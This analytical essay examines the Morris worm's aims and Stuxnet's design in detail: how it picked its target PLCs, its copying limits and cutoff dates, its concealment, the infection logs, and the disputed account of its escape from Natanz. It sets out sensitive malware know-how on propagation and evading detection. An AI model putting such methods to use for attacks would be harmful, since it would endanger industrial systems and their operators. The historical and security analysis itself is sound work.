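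Some delays had nothing to do with the network. Staff at Berkeley and MIT knew early on Thursday that repairing sendmail would not keep the worm out, but nobody published this until 2:50 pm, after the worm had returned to repaired machines at Purdue. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about 8 am and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message for 12 hours. Most of the groups that reconstructed the worm's code agreed to keep it private, because anyone could have added a destructive line or two and released it again before other sites were repaired.

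No one has estimated how much of the lost time came from the worm's copies and how much from disconnection. The two would be hard to separate, because administrators would not have disconnected anything without the worm, and disconnection must have prevented some infections. Still, attributing every hour offline to the copies overstates their direct effect.

### What Morris wanted

The evidence on Morris's aims comes from his trial, the commission's inquiry and the program itself.

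According to the Second Circuit, whose account is the most detailed, Morris knew that surplus copies would slow a machine down and give the worm away. He expected shutdowns to remove any that his check had missed, since a typical computer was shut down every week or two. The Chicago log suggests that he badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. Suppose he would have accepted one extra permanent copy per machine per week. Since one in seven new copies was exempt from the check, that would allow one arrival a day. The physics machine at Chicago was logging attacks at a rate of about 720 a day. Some of these must have failed, and this machine may have been an extreme case, but his estimate was probably too low by a factor of hundreds for machines like it.

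Morris's efforts to hide the worm support the court's account. The worm posed as an ordinary command interpreter, erased the command that had started it, kept the system from saving a record if it crashed, and stored its text in a simple code. The FBI's account of the case, hosted by MuckRock, a site that publishes government records, similarly describes a program meant to spread "slowly and secretly". The overload exposed the worm within hours, which is the best reason to think that Morris did not intend it.

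A hostile program would also be concealed, so concealment does not prove that Morris meant well. The court wrote that his goal was to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, but a program that nobody notices demonstrates nothing until its author reveals it, and the court's account of the facts includes no plan to do so. Spafford objected to confident claims that the worm was a demonstration or a harmless experiment, because Morris's reasons for writing it could not be determined from the code.

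The lack of destructive functions is stronger evidence, though only about the version he released. Spafford and others who read the code agreed that Morris could easily have added commands to delete files. But the program that fetched the worm's files had room for 20 and used only three, which led some people to suspect that he was planning a larger version. Eichin and Rochlis noticed that he hadn't disguised the descriptive names of the worm's internal routines, which would have been easy to do, and thought this gave some support to the idea that he released it too early. If he did, the missing functions are weaker evidence of his final plans. Spafford adds that, according to the commission's report, comments in Morris's own copy of the code suggested "even more sinister possibilities", but he does not quote the comments.

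The commission concluded that Morris probably intended the worm to spread widely but probably did not intend it to destroy data. It found no evidence that he wanted uncontrolled copying. This last finding is weaker than it sounds, because Morris refused to be interviewed on his lawyer's advice and the commission could not reach Graham. A week before the release, Graham had emailed Morris to ask for news of "the brilliant project". The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* said the commission was "left to speculate" about Morris's reasons. The commission suggested, among other possibilities, that he had been absorbed in his creation and had no clear purpose.

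Morris deliberately released the worm and meant it to spread widely. It needed a complicated command to start, he had been testing its attacks for two weeks, and he released it through another university to cover his tracks. Some of his defenders go too far in calling the whole episode an accident. An unnamed friend in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, for example, described him as a curious person who "accidentally opened a Pandoras box". The evidence for an accident concerns only the number of copies and the damage they did.

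In 2003 Spafford wrote that Morris's conduct since the trial tended to support his claim that he had meant no harm, but that Morris had never discussed his motives in public. It is still unclear how long Morris wanted the worm to run, whether he meant to announce it, and how much he was willing to let it slow other people's computers.

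## How Stuxnet selected its target and limited its copying

Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage one kind of machinery and leave everything else running. They gave the program far more checks than Morris had given his, but the checks on copying were looser than those on the payload, and none capped the number of computers the worm could infect.

### Why the worm had to copy itself

A PLC has no screen or keyboard, so engineers program it from a Windows computer. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems specialist Langner (2013) explains that engineers often use laptops because many controllers have no network connection and must be configured on site. To change the code on the controllers at Natanz, an attacker therefore had to get a program onto one of the computers that engineers connected to them.

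Symantec's analysts thought that most of these computers were not on a network either. They suggested a likely route, which they labelled as speculation. Someone with access to the organisation, perhaps a contractor, would bring the worm in on a removable drive. It would then spread over the local network, and eventually an infected computer would copy it to a drive that an engineer plugged into the right laptop. The makers did not need to know in advance which computer or drive that would be.

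Langner thinks the makers also used copying to replace human helpers. Version 0.5, the oldest known, could infect only computers with Siemens engineering software, and he believes the makers could at first get it onto the computers of people with authorised access. In his view, they later added other ways for it to spread because they had lost this access, or because outside firms they could not reach directly had installed the equipment they now wanted to attack. He adds that a worm that spread by itself could have found secret enrichment plants the makers did not know about. These are inferences from changes in the code, and the makers could have made the same changes simply because they were impatient with the results of version 0.5.

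### The payload conditions

The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet ran a series of checks before sabotaging anything, most of them on the Windows computer and the last one on the PLC.

Stuxnet needed a computer with Step 7, the Siemens software for programming PLCs. Step 7 communicates with a PLC through a library, a file of shared routines, which Stuxnet replaced with its own version. This version passed calls to 93 of the library's 109 functions on to the original and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read and write the PLC's code. The worm could then change a PLC's program while showing the engineer the old one.

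Every 15 minutes, the worm examined the PLCs that the computer communicated with. It looked for one Siemens model, the 315-2, and if it found one, read its configuration. The PLC had to use a particular communications module and control at least 33 frequency converters of two makes, which Symantec identified as Fararo Paya of Tehran and Vacon of Finland. A frequency converter sets the speed of a motor by changing the frequency of its power supply. If the configuration matched, the worm wrote its attack code to the PLC.

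The attack code then monitored the speeds that the converters reported. It acted only if these were between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, and Symantec calculated that it needed about 13 days of such readings first. Frequency converters are common in water systems, ventilation and pipelines, but this range is far above the 50 or 60 Hz of ordinary mains power. Langner gives the normal speed of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge as 63,000 revolutions per minute, or 1,050 per second, which is well inside the range.

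| Condition | What the worm did if it was not met |
|---|---|
| The computer has Step 7 | Stayed on the computer, hid its files and kept copying itself |
| The PLC is a 315-2 | Left the PLC alone, with a possible exception for the larger 417 model |
| The PLC has the right module and at least 33 converters of the two makes | Left the PLC alone |
| The converters run at 807 to 1,210 Hz for long enough | Left its code on the PLC, where it went on waiting |

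Once all the conditions were met, the code waited two more hours and then raised the converters' frequency to 1,410 Hz, about a third above the centrifuges' normal speed. This attack lasted 15 minutes. After about 27 days of normal running, the code spent 50 minutes slowing the motors almost to a stop, at 2 Hz, and bringing them back up to 1,064 Hz. It then alternated between the two attacks at similar intervals.

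During an attack, the worm suspended the PLC's program, including a routine that might have shut the machinery down safely. Symantec's analysts believed that the worm also replayed earlier speed readings to the operators' monitoring software. But Langner says that only the older attack, in version 0.5, used recordings, and that in the later one the displays kept showing old values because the suspended program had stopped updating them. In both accounts, the operators' screens would have shown normal speeds.

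These conditions excluded almost every industrial site, but they were only a loose match for the setup at Natanz. The centrifuges there were arranged in groups joined by pipes, called cascades, and Langner says that one 315 controlled all 164 motors in a cascade. The worm required only a fifth of that number. Not every PLC had to pass the speed check, either. Once one 315 was ready, the worm signalled the others connected to the same Windows computer to start the sabotage immediately, even if they had not finished waiting. Neither Symantec nor McDonald and colleagues report sabotage at any other plant, although the worm's concealment would have made it hard to recognise.

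### Unfinished code for a larger controller

The later versions also contained code to attack the Siemens 417, a larger PLC. Symantec found this code unfinished and described its behavior inconsistently. In one passage, Symantec writes that the worm never purposely copied the attack code to a PLC. In its step-by-step account, Symantec writes that the worm copied the code whenever an engineer updated the program on a 417, and that only the change needed to start the attack failed.

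If the detailed account is correct, the payload conditions had a gap. Symantec noted that the attack on the 417, unlike the one on the 315, did not look for particular values in the PLC's configuration. The worm could therefore have put inactive code on a 417 that had nothing to do with centrifuges. Symantec also found that if the PLC had a data block with the same number as one of Stuxnet's, the worm could change three bytes in it and might disrupt the PLC's operation. The analysts had not worked out the exact conditions for copying this code, so it is uncertain how many uninvolved controllers were at risk.

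McDonald and colleagues later found the finished attack, with much stricter conditions, in version 0.5. It read the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors. Each label had to name a type of device, a module numbered from A21 to A28, and one of 18 cascades. Public descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28. The device numbers had to fit a cascade of up to 164 centrifuges, and any stage they gave had to be one of 15. The worm scored the cascades it found and chose the six that matched best.

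Even then, version 0.5 waited until the plant was running steadily. For example, at least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 days. Three to seven valves in a certain group also had to have opened in the past two days. The worm then closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out, which raised the pressure.

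The attack was fragile because it matched one plant so closely. Langner points out that almost any change to the plant's layout could have made the attack ineffective, and that Iran did change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. The later attack depended much less on the layout, which means the makers relaxed the payload conditions in the same versions that spread more widely. If Langner is right that they were also looking for unknown plants, they had a good reason to relax the conditions as well as widen the spread, since another plant would probably not use Natanz's labels.

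### Spread limits by route

Most of Symantec's analysis concerns the March 2010 version of Stuxnet. The table lists the limits Symantec found on each method that version used to spread to new hosts.

| Route | How the copy got in | Limits on this route |
|---|---|---|
| Removable drives | Ran when somebody viewed the drive's contents | Deleted itself from the drive after infecting three computers; a host stopped infecting drives after 21 days; no new drives after 24 June 2012 |
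| Local network: printer service | Used a flaw in Windows | Only before 1 June 2011 |
| Local network: Windows Server service | Used a flaw that Microsoft had already repaired | Only before 1 January 2030, and only if antivirus definitions were older than 2009 |
| Local network: shared folders | Used the access rights of existing accounts | No date or count reported |
| Local network: servers for WinCC, the Siemens monitoring software | Used a password built into the software | No date or count reported |
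| Step 7 project folders | Ran when an engineer opened the project | Only projects used in the past three and a half years, and no sample projects |
| Every route | Installed itself on the new host | No installation after 24 June 2012 |

The limit of three applied only to a copy on a removable drive. Popular accounts often apply it to computers instead. According to *An Overview of the Industrial Worm Called StuxNet*, for example, safeguards kept each infected computer from spreading the worm to more than three others. Symantec found no such rule. In its first 21 days, an infected computer could infect any number of drives, if each had at least three files and 5 megabytes of free space. It could also infect any vulnerable computer on its local network, even after the 21 days.

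The makers could also change the limits easily, because they kept many of them in a block of settings separate from the main code. One setting turned off the time check for drives, and another made the worm clean infected drives instead of infecting new ones. The April 2010 version postponed the date on which copying to drives would stop, according to Symantec, which did not give the old or new date.

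Stuxnet's check for existing copies was much simpler than Morris's and seems to have worked. A new copy checked whether the computer already had one and compared version numbers, and the newer version replaced the older one. There was no random draw and no exemption for one copy in seven. Symantec found that the file Stuxnet sent through the printer service could contain several copies of the program and grow unusually large, but it did not report computers slowing down as running copies accumulated.

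### What stopped on 24 June 2012

Accounts differ on how much of Stuxnet's spread ended on its end date. *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, published on Securelist by the antivirus company Kaspersky, says the worm stopped infecting USB drives on that date, and notes that one of its network methods checked only that the date was before January 2030. Lemos (2012), in *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware*, also reported that copying to USB drives had ended but that Stuxnet was "not dead". A reader could easily conclude that the worm could keep spreading over networks for another 17 years.

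Symantec's analysis shows that the end date had a wider effect. However a copy reached a computer, it read the end date from its settings while installing itself and quit if that date had passed, then checked again a few steps later. A copy could therefore still break into a computer over the network in 2013, but it would not install itself there. The 2030 date would have mattered only if the makers had released copies with a later end date.

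The end date did not remove the worm from computers it had already infected. The *Overview* is also wrong to say that Stuxnet would erase itself on 24 June 2012. Symantec did not connect the program's uninstall routine with the date. Attack code on a PLC would also have stayed there until an engineer reloaded the PLC from a clean computer. The date check relied on the host's own clock, so after the deadline the worm could still have infected a computer set to the wrong year.

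This cutoff date was the only limit that covered every route, and it came three years after the first known infection with the 2009 version. It did not limit how many hosts the worm could reach before then. Securelist's analysts inferred from the dates that the makers expected to update the worm by June 2011 and to retire or replace it by June 2012.

### No limit to Iran or to Siemens computers

None of the checks that Symantec describes restricted copying to Iran. When the worm installed itself, it checked the version of Windows and quit on 64-bit systems. It also quit if it found security software it could not get around, or a certain number in the Windows registry, a store of system settings. The analysts thought the number might be a "do not infect" marker, which the makers could have used to protect particular computers. But such a marker would exclude only the computers that had it,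 and any other computer with a suitable version of Windows could still be infected.

Stuxnet installed itself and spread whether or not a computer had Siemens software. It checked for the software and used the result in its reports to the makers' servers. The makers could have limited copying to computers with the software, but the worm might have had to pass through ordinary office computers to reach an engineer's laptop, and this limit could have stopped it on the way.

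Some routes were narrower. An infected project could spread the worm only to a computer with the software to open it, and the WinCC route worked only on WinCC servers. Langner stresses that the worm never attacked random internet addresses. It spread only between computers that shared a network or exchanged files on drives. This made it more likely to reach people who worked with the first victims than strangers, but such connections extend beyond a single factory or country.

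### Why three computers per drive did not limit the total

The worm could stay within the limit on drives and still keep spreading. Suppose somebody plugs an infected drive into three clean computers, and the copy on the drive then deletes itself. Each of the three computers infects one fresh drive within its 21 days, and each drive infects three more computers. The number of new infections triples in each round, from 3 to 9 to 27. After seven rounds, 1,093 drives have infected 3,279 computers, and no drive has infected more than three. At 21 days per round, this would take about five months.

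If each infected computer infects an average of *d* new drives, and each drive infects three computers, then each computer leads to an average of 3*d* more. The infections die out only if *d* is less than one third, or fewer than one new infected drive for every three infected computers. A stricter limit on the number of computers each drive can infect would raise this threshold, but the infection could still spread above it. The table compares a few cases, each starting with a single infected drive.

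| Fresh drives infected by each computer | Computers infected by each drive | New computers in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total after seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 3, 2.3, 1.7 | About 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3, 9, 27 | 3,279 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 127 |

In the last case, each drive infects only one computer, but the total still doubles with every round. The copy on each drive counts only the computers it has infected, so no copy contains a count of the total. Morris's check, which applied to each machine separately, had a similar weakness.

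The example overstates the spread by assuming that every drive is plugged into three clean computers, which would be harder to find in an office where the worm was already common. But it also leaves out the network routes, which had no three-computer limit, so a single infection from a drive could lead to many more in the same building. Symantec mentions a check that the drive had not just been infected, but no lasting record of earlier infections, so a drive that had reached its limit could probably pick up a new copy later and infect more computers.

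Symantec's evidence does not show how much the limit on drives slowed the worm in practice. When its analysts reconstructed chains of infection, most computers seemed to have infected only one other. The analysts attributed this partly to the limit, but thought the small number of samples they had recovered was probably a bigger reason.

The makers could have limited the length of each chain instead. Each copy carried a record of the computers its line of copies had passed through, so they could have added a rule that stopped copying after a certain number of steps. With a maximum of three steps, the first drive in the example would lead to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 infected computers. This would not have been a firm cap either, since a computer could infect many drives. The makers would also have had to guess how many steps lay between the first infected computer and the engineer's laptop, and if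 they guessed too low, the worm would never reach the laptop.

### Wider reach and less control

Version 0.5 spread much more narrowly. The table compares it with the later versions, using McDonald and colleagues' list of routes.

| | Version 0.5 | June 2009 | March and April 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7 project files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removable drives | Only through project files on the drive | Through autorun, a Windows feature that starts programs from a drive | When somebody viewed the drive's contents |
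| Local network | Only updates between existing copies | Two flaws in Windows, shared folders and WinCC servers | The same as June 2009 |
| Last date for new hosts | 4 July 2009 | 24 June 2012 | 24 June 2012 |

Version 0.5 was in circulation by November 2007, when somebody submitted it to a public malware-scanning service. The makers built the next known version on 22 June 2009, 12 days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading. The timing suggests that they planned a replacement, although McDonald and colleagues believe there were other versions that nobody has recovered.

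The new routes let the worm travel through computers that had nothing to do with PLCs. Version 0.5 could reach an engineer's computer only through a project file, which somebody had to bring on a drive or send, such as by email. The later versions could start on almost any Windows computer in a company that dealt with the plant and spread from there towards an engineer's computer.

In exchange, the makers gave up much of their control over which computers the worm infected. Version 0.5 could have reached Siemens engineers in other countries, but it could not infect a computer that lacked the software to open the infected project. This limit was a side effect of how the makers had chosen to spread the worm, and it restricted the worm to one type of computer more effectively than any rule in the later versions.

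The new routes also made the worm easier to discover. Langner says that version 0.5 looked much like an ordinary or pirated Step 7 project, and no antivirus company recognised it in 2007. Later versions used several previously unknown flaws in Windows, along with stolen digital certificates that made the worm's files look like legitimate software. Once an antivirus company came across the worm, these features gave the company good reason to investigate.

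Stuxnet's makers never had close control over individual copies. McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 could download new code from the makers' servers, but that the makers could not control its actions in detail. The makers also programmed it to stop contacting the servers on 11 January 2009, almost six months before it was due to stop spreading.

The later versions could also contact the makers' servers, but Langner argues that the makers still could not have called off the attack. He found nothing in the worm that would have let them disable its code on infected PLCs, and Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the servers in August 2010. Before the block, though, his argument is a little too strong, because the makers could in principle have sent out a program that cleaned PLCs. But that program would have had to cross the same air gap as the worm and reach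 a computer that an engineer then connected to each infected PLC.

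## Where Stuxnet spread, and whether it escaped from Natanz

Stuxnet seems to have spread around the world from the companies its makers infected in order to reach the Natanz plant. The infection logs that researchers recovered from copies of the worm all begin at companies outside Natanz. Officials involved in the operation gave a different account, saying that a programming error had let the worm out of the plant.

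### Counting the infected computers

New copies of Stuxnet sent reports to two web addresses set up by its makers. According to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, Symantec got permission to redirect both addresses to its response centre in Dublin. From 20 July 2010, its staff counted the infected computers that made contact.

By 29 September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected hosts, roughly 60% of them in Iran. They connected from more than 40,000 external internet addresses in over 155 countries. There were fewer addresses than hosts because computers in one office often share an address.

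This method missed computers cleaned before 20 July and those that could not reach the internet, including any infected machine behind the air gap at Natanz. By 22 August, new infections in Iran had stopped appearing in the data, most likely because Iran had blocked traffic to the servers. New infections in other countries kept appearing for another five weeks, so Iran's true share was probably higher than 60%.

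Later accounts give much larger totals. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) refers to "hundreds of thousands" of computers. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about the worm, testified at a US House subcommittee hearing on Stuxnet in July 2025 that it had spread to millions of machines, though she said nobody knew the exact number (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026). Neither source explains the basis for its figure. The total must have grown after September 2010, because copies could still install themselves until June 2012. But to reach even one million, it would have had to grow tenfold after antivirus companies had begun to detect the worm and Microsoft had started fixing the flaws it used. Symantec's figure is the best available, though it is only a minimum for September 2010.

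### The log in each copy

Whenever Stuxnet infected a computer, it added an entry to a list stored in its settings. The entry recorded the time, the computer's name and its network domain, which often identifies the organisation. The 2010 versions also recorded the computer's network addresses. The new copy then carried the whole list to the next host.

Suppose the worm passes from computer A to B, and from B to both C and D. A sample recovered from C lists A, B and C, and one from D lists A, B and D. Together, the two samples reveal four infections and show that the worm spread from B along two paths. In the same way, a few thousand samples could document many more infections.

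When Symantec first described the log in September 2010, it had too few samples to learn much from it. Six other companies, including Microsoft and Kaspersky, then contributed their own samples. By February 2011 Symantec had 3,280 different samples, which recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

Symantec did not name the five organisations. Kaspersky identified them in 2014 from the domain names in more than 2,000 samples it had collected. The dates in the table are Symantec's.

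| Symantec's label | Company, according to Kaspersky | First infections | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | Foolad Technic, which builds automation systems for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 | Apparently the same computer both times |
| Domain B | Behpajooh, an industrial automation firm | 28 June 2009, 23 March 2010, 13 May 2010 | The March infection spread furthest of all |
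| Domain C | Neda Industrial Group, also in automation | 7 July 2009 | No spread outside the company |
| Domain D | Control-Gostar Jahed, also in automation | 19 July 2009 | No spread outside the company |
| Domain E | Probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges | Three on 11 May 2010 | Three computers infected from one USB drive, in Symantec's view |

Kaspersky dates the infection at Control-Gostar Jahed to 7 July, 12 days earlier than Symantec does. It also considered a second company, Kala Naft, as a possible match for Domain E. The infection times come from the infected computers' clocks, which Symantec warned might be wrong. Two of the infections at Domain E are 17 seconds apart, which is very little time to move a drive between computers, so at least one of those clocks may have been slightly off.

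The makers compiled the June 2009 version about 12 hours before its first recorded infection, at Foolad Technic. Kaspersky concluded that the short gap almost ruled out infection by USB drive, because nobody could have carried a drive from the makers to the company in time. That conclusion seems too strong, because the makers could have sent the file electronically to somebody in Iran, who then copied it to a drive.

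### How one computer led to most of the traced infections

The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the infections Symantec traced, or about 8,300. The logs contain only one initial infection with that version, on a computer at Behpajooh on 23 March. Changes in the computer's network address led Kaspersky to suspect that it was a laptop.

On 24 April the worm passed from Behpajooh to a network with the domain name MSCCO. Kaspersky thinks the network most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker, which used many computers and did business with dozens of other firms. The worm spread from there to thousands of systems within two or three months, and by July this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

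The makers infected Behpajooh two other times, but those infections hardly spread. One of them, in May 2010, used almost the same version as the March infection, so the code can't explain the whole difference. Symantec suggested that the March infection might have started in a less secure department, or that the samples gave a distorted picture. Kaspersky attributes the wider spread in March to the worm reaching the steel maker. If Kaspersky is right, the size of the outbreak depended heavily on which company a Behpajooh computer or drive happened to connect with next, which the makers could hardly have predicted.

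Symantec traced about 12,000 of the more than 100,000 infections back to ten computers, although Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* says that all of them went back to those ten. Symantec's samples were not random, since they came from whatever files antivirus companies had managed to collect, and few were of the June 2009 version. Symantec thought there had probably been a fourth version, which nobody had recovered.

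### The officials' account of an escape

The idea that Stuxnet escaped comes mainly from the officials who spoke to Sanger. In their account, an error in the code let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges at Natanz. When the engineer left the plant and connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that its surroundings had changed and began copying itself around the world.

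Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, was one of three officials who told President Obama the news in the summer of 2010. One of the briefers suspected that Israel had modified the program but did not know whether the Americans had been involved. Vice President Biden blamed the Israelis. Sanger wrote that it was unclear who had introduced the error.

Their description does not fit the recovered code very well. Symantec found no check that tested whether the worm was inside Natanz before letting it copy itself, so a failure of such a check could not explain the spread. Stuxnet also did not attack addresses across the internet, so connecting an infected laptop to the internet would not have been enough to spread it around the world.

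The dates also fit poorly with the officials' account. The officials said the escape became clear in the summer of 2010, shortly after the makers had sent a new version into Natanz. By then the worm had been spreading from Behpajooh since March, and the first recorded infections outside the plant had occurred a year earlier.

The officials' account may be a garbled version of something true. The March 2010 version spread from removable drives more effectively than its predecessor. If Israeli programmers had made that change, American officials who learned of it only after the outbreak might well have called it an error. This is speculation, but it would explain why the officials spoke of a modification and why nobody has pointed to a faulty line of code.

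### What the logs rule out

In November 2014, when Zetter's book came out, researchers at Symantec and Kaspersky published their conclusions about the worm's route. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that Symantec's Liam O Murchu concluded from the logs that all the infections began outside Natanz.

This is strong evidence that the outbreak did not begin inside the plant, but "originated" refers only to the first entry in each log. If a copy started at Behpajooh, reached Natanz, and then left on an engineer's laptop, its log would still begin at Behpajooh. The table compares the possible routes.

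| Possible route | Order of entries in the log | What the published evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| The makers place the worm in Natanz, and it gets out | Natanz, engineer's laptop, other computers | No traced infection began this way |
| The worm enters Natanz from an outside company, then gets out | Company, Natanz, engineer's laptop, other computers | The starting points alone cannot exclude it |
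| The worm spreads from an outside company to its business partners | Company, partner, other computers | Kaspersky describes this route for the largest branch |

To rule out the second route, researchers would have to show that none of the later entries belonged to a computer from Natanz. Symantec found 1,800 different domain names in the logs but did not publish the list. Some entries might also be impossible to place, because an engineer's laptop might not have a name that identifies the plant. Kaspersky's account explains the largest branch without Natanz, however, since the worm went straight from Behpajooh to the steel maker and could already reach thousands of computers.

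An outbreak that began inside the plant could have gone unrecorded only if it was small or the samples missed it. If 1% of all infections had come from such an outbreak, a representative set of 12,000 would contain about 120 of them. This estimate is rough, because the actual samples were not representative and infections in the same branch tend to turn up together. Still, an escape is very unlikely to have caused most of the worldwide spread without leaving a trace in the logs.

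The logs also don't show how the worm got into Natanz. No sample in Symantec's or Kaspersky's account comes from inside the plant, so we don't know which of the five companies, if any, the successful copy passed through. Sanger's sources said that the makers relied on both spies and unwitting helpers with access to the plant, and that USB drives were critical for the first variants. These people may have delivered an early version directly, but the logs cover only the versions from 2009 and 2010.

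### Error, accepted cost or plan

Even if the worm never escaped from Natanz, its makers may not have wanted it on 100,000 computers. Kaspersky attributes the wide spread to "certain errors or design flaws" and says that the attackers lost control. But it doesn't identify any error, and the chain of infections it describes could have happened without one, because the program was written to copy itself from one company's network to another's through shared drives and files.

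The makers' choice of first victims suggests that they expected the worm to spread somewhat beyond those victims. All five organisations were outside the plant, and most were automation firms with many industrial customers. If the worm was meant to travel from these firms to Natanz, it was bound to reach some of their other customers as well. Symantec suggests that the attackers may have considered such infections necessary, but elsewhere describes them as unintentional side effects. The choice of victims fits the first description better.

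The makers' actions in the spring of 2010 support the same conclusion. They infected Foolad Technic again on 26 April, two days after the worm had reached the steel maker, and infected Domain E and Behpajooh in May. Every copy that could reach the internet reported its host's name and domain to their servers, so they could have noticed that the worm was spreading among companies they had not chosen. Either they did not look, or they did not consider the spread a reason to stop. They had compiled this last version on 14 April, so they can't have designed it in response to the outbreak, but they released it afterwards.

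Langner speculates that between 2008 and 2009 the makers came to see the operation as the first field experiment with a new kind of weapon, and that they may no longer have cared much whether anyone discovered it. He points out that the later attack was crude. Staff in the hall could have heard at least 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The makers also left the older attack's unused code in the later versions, and it became the best evidence of Stuxnet's target. Carelessness would explain these features equally well.

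The White House's reaction is evidence against a plan to spread the worm worldwide. According to Sanger, Obama asked whether they should shut the operation down, and he got only hedged answers when he asked about possible damage outside the plant. If the makers had planned for a global outbreak, someone should have had those answers ready. But the people at the meeting were not the programmers, and the officials who later described it had an obvious interest in presenting the spread as a mistake and in blaming an ally for it.

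The makers probably accepted infections at the first companies and their business partners in order to reach Natanz, and underestimated how many there would be. It is less certain that they accepted the risk of discovery. When Obama learned that the code was public, he let the attacks continue, but by then he could no longer prevent its discovery.

### Centrifuges lost at Natanz

The usual estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges comes from a December 2010 analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, which D'Ascanio reprints. The Institute found that Iran had removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, more than it would have expected even from a model that often broke. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from Zetter's book, describes inspectors also finding centrifuges failing at an unprecedented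 rate in January 2010.

The Institute inferred from the replacements that the centrifuges had broken, and it called Stuxnet only "a reasonable explanation" for the damage. It was not sure the attacks could have caused it. In the 15 minutes allowed for the high-speed attack, the motors might not have reached the full 1,410 Hz, although the speeds they did reach might still have been destructive. In the low-speed attack, the motors might have slowed by less than 200 Hz before the attack ended. The plant's own controls might also have reduced the effect.

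Statements from Iran support claims of some damage but give no number. President Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". That timing roughly matches the infections of June and July 2009.

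Sanger's sources also gave a figure of just under 1,000 centrifuges, out of about 5,000 then running, but they dated the loss to the summer of 2010, within a week or so of the White House meeting. That was at least several months after Iran replaced the centrifuges the Institute counted. There may have been two episodes, since the officials said only that the attack had temporarily disabled the machines. If there was only one, the officials got its date wrong, which is another reason to doubt their account of an escape in those same weeks.

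Iran may also have removed more centrifuges than Stuxnet broke. The officials told Sanger that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians would shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and that camera images showed them removing machines that had seemed to work. Six groups of 164 make 984, which is close to both estimates. The figure of 1,000 may therefore reflect six groups that Iran removed entirely, with an unknown number of the machines broken.

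Langner is more sceptical still. He points out that no outsider knows how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. He also thinks the makers wanted to wear out the centrifuges gradually and avoid a spectacular failure. The later attack left the plant's protection system running, though disabling it would have been easy and would have made the damage far worse. If he is right, a modest loss doesn't mean the attack failed.

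How much time Iran lost is also disputed. According to Sanger, estimates inside the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, while other experts, some of them in government, noted that enrichment had steadily recovered. Langner adds that Iran could build these centrifuges faster than they broke. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of the 2025 hearing, the chairman says that Stuxnet "reportedly" destroyed 1,000 centrifuges but offers no new evidence.

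### Damage outside the plant

Zetter told the House subcommittee that Stuxnet had not sabotaged any systems outside Natanz, because its makers had designed it to avoid collateral damage. Kaspersky writes that it spread "without any visible damage to home and corporate PCs". The main technical analyses confirm no physical damage elsewhere, so the payload conditions seem to have worked, unless the worm concealed a small fault at another plant.

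The main burden on bystanders was the work of finding and removing the worm. Symantec and Kaspersky counted infections but did not estimate how much work this took, and there was no trial like Morris's where affected organisations could present their losses. If each of the 100,000 computers took one hour to clean, the work would total 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. An industrial site would probably have needed longer, because its engineers also had to check project files and controllers.

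The operation also harmed Realtek and JMicron, whose stolen digital certificates the makers used. Symantec thought someone might have entered the companies' premises to take the certificates. Verisign, which managed them, revoked both in July 2010. The companies would have suffered this harm even if the worm had infected only one computer, but its spread exposed the theft.

### Discovery and reuse

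For the makers, the most serious consequence of the spread was that outsiders obtained the program. Grooten attributes Stuxnet's discovery to its spread from Behpajooh. VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June 2010, less than three months after the March infection there. By 6 August, Symantec had described how the worm hid code on PLCs, and on 30 September the company published a comprehensive analysis. Symantec's analysts thought the initial attack was probably over by the time anyone discovered the worm, in which case the discovery did not change the result of that attack.

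Stuxnet's makers did lose some tools. The worm used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet repaired, and Microsoft repaired the first in August 2010 and another in September. These repairs protected every Windows user who installed them, including people the worm had never reached. Sanger reports that Iran announced a military cyber unit in 2011, but by mid-2012 he had seen little sign that retaliation had begun.

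Other attackers could also study the program. Langner estimated in 2013 that about 30 countries had offensive cyber programmes, and he expected all the serious ones to copy Stuxnet's methods. The attack on Natanz required detailed knowledge of one plant, but he thought the general approach could be used almost anywhere. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes his prediction that programmers would also package such methods into tools for less skilled people.

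It is hard to say how much of this risk came from the worm's spread. Researchers needed only one good sample to analyze the program, and other attackers probably learned more from the published analyses than from infected computers. Some of the methods were also not new. Symantec's timeline shows that criminals were using the Windows shortcut flaw in November 2008, well before Stuxnet did, and that a security magazine published details of the printer flaw in April 2009.

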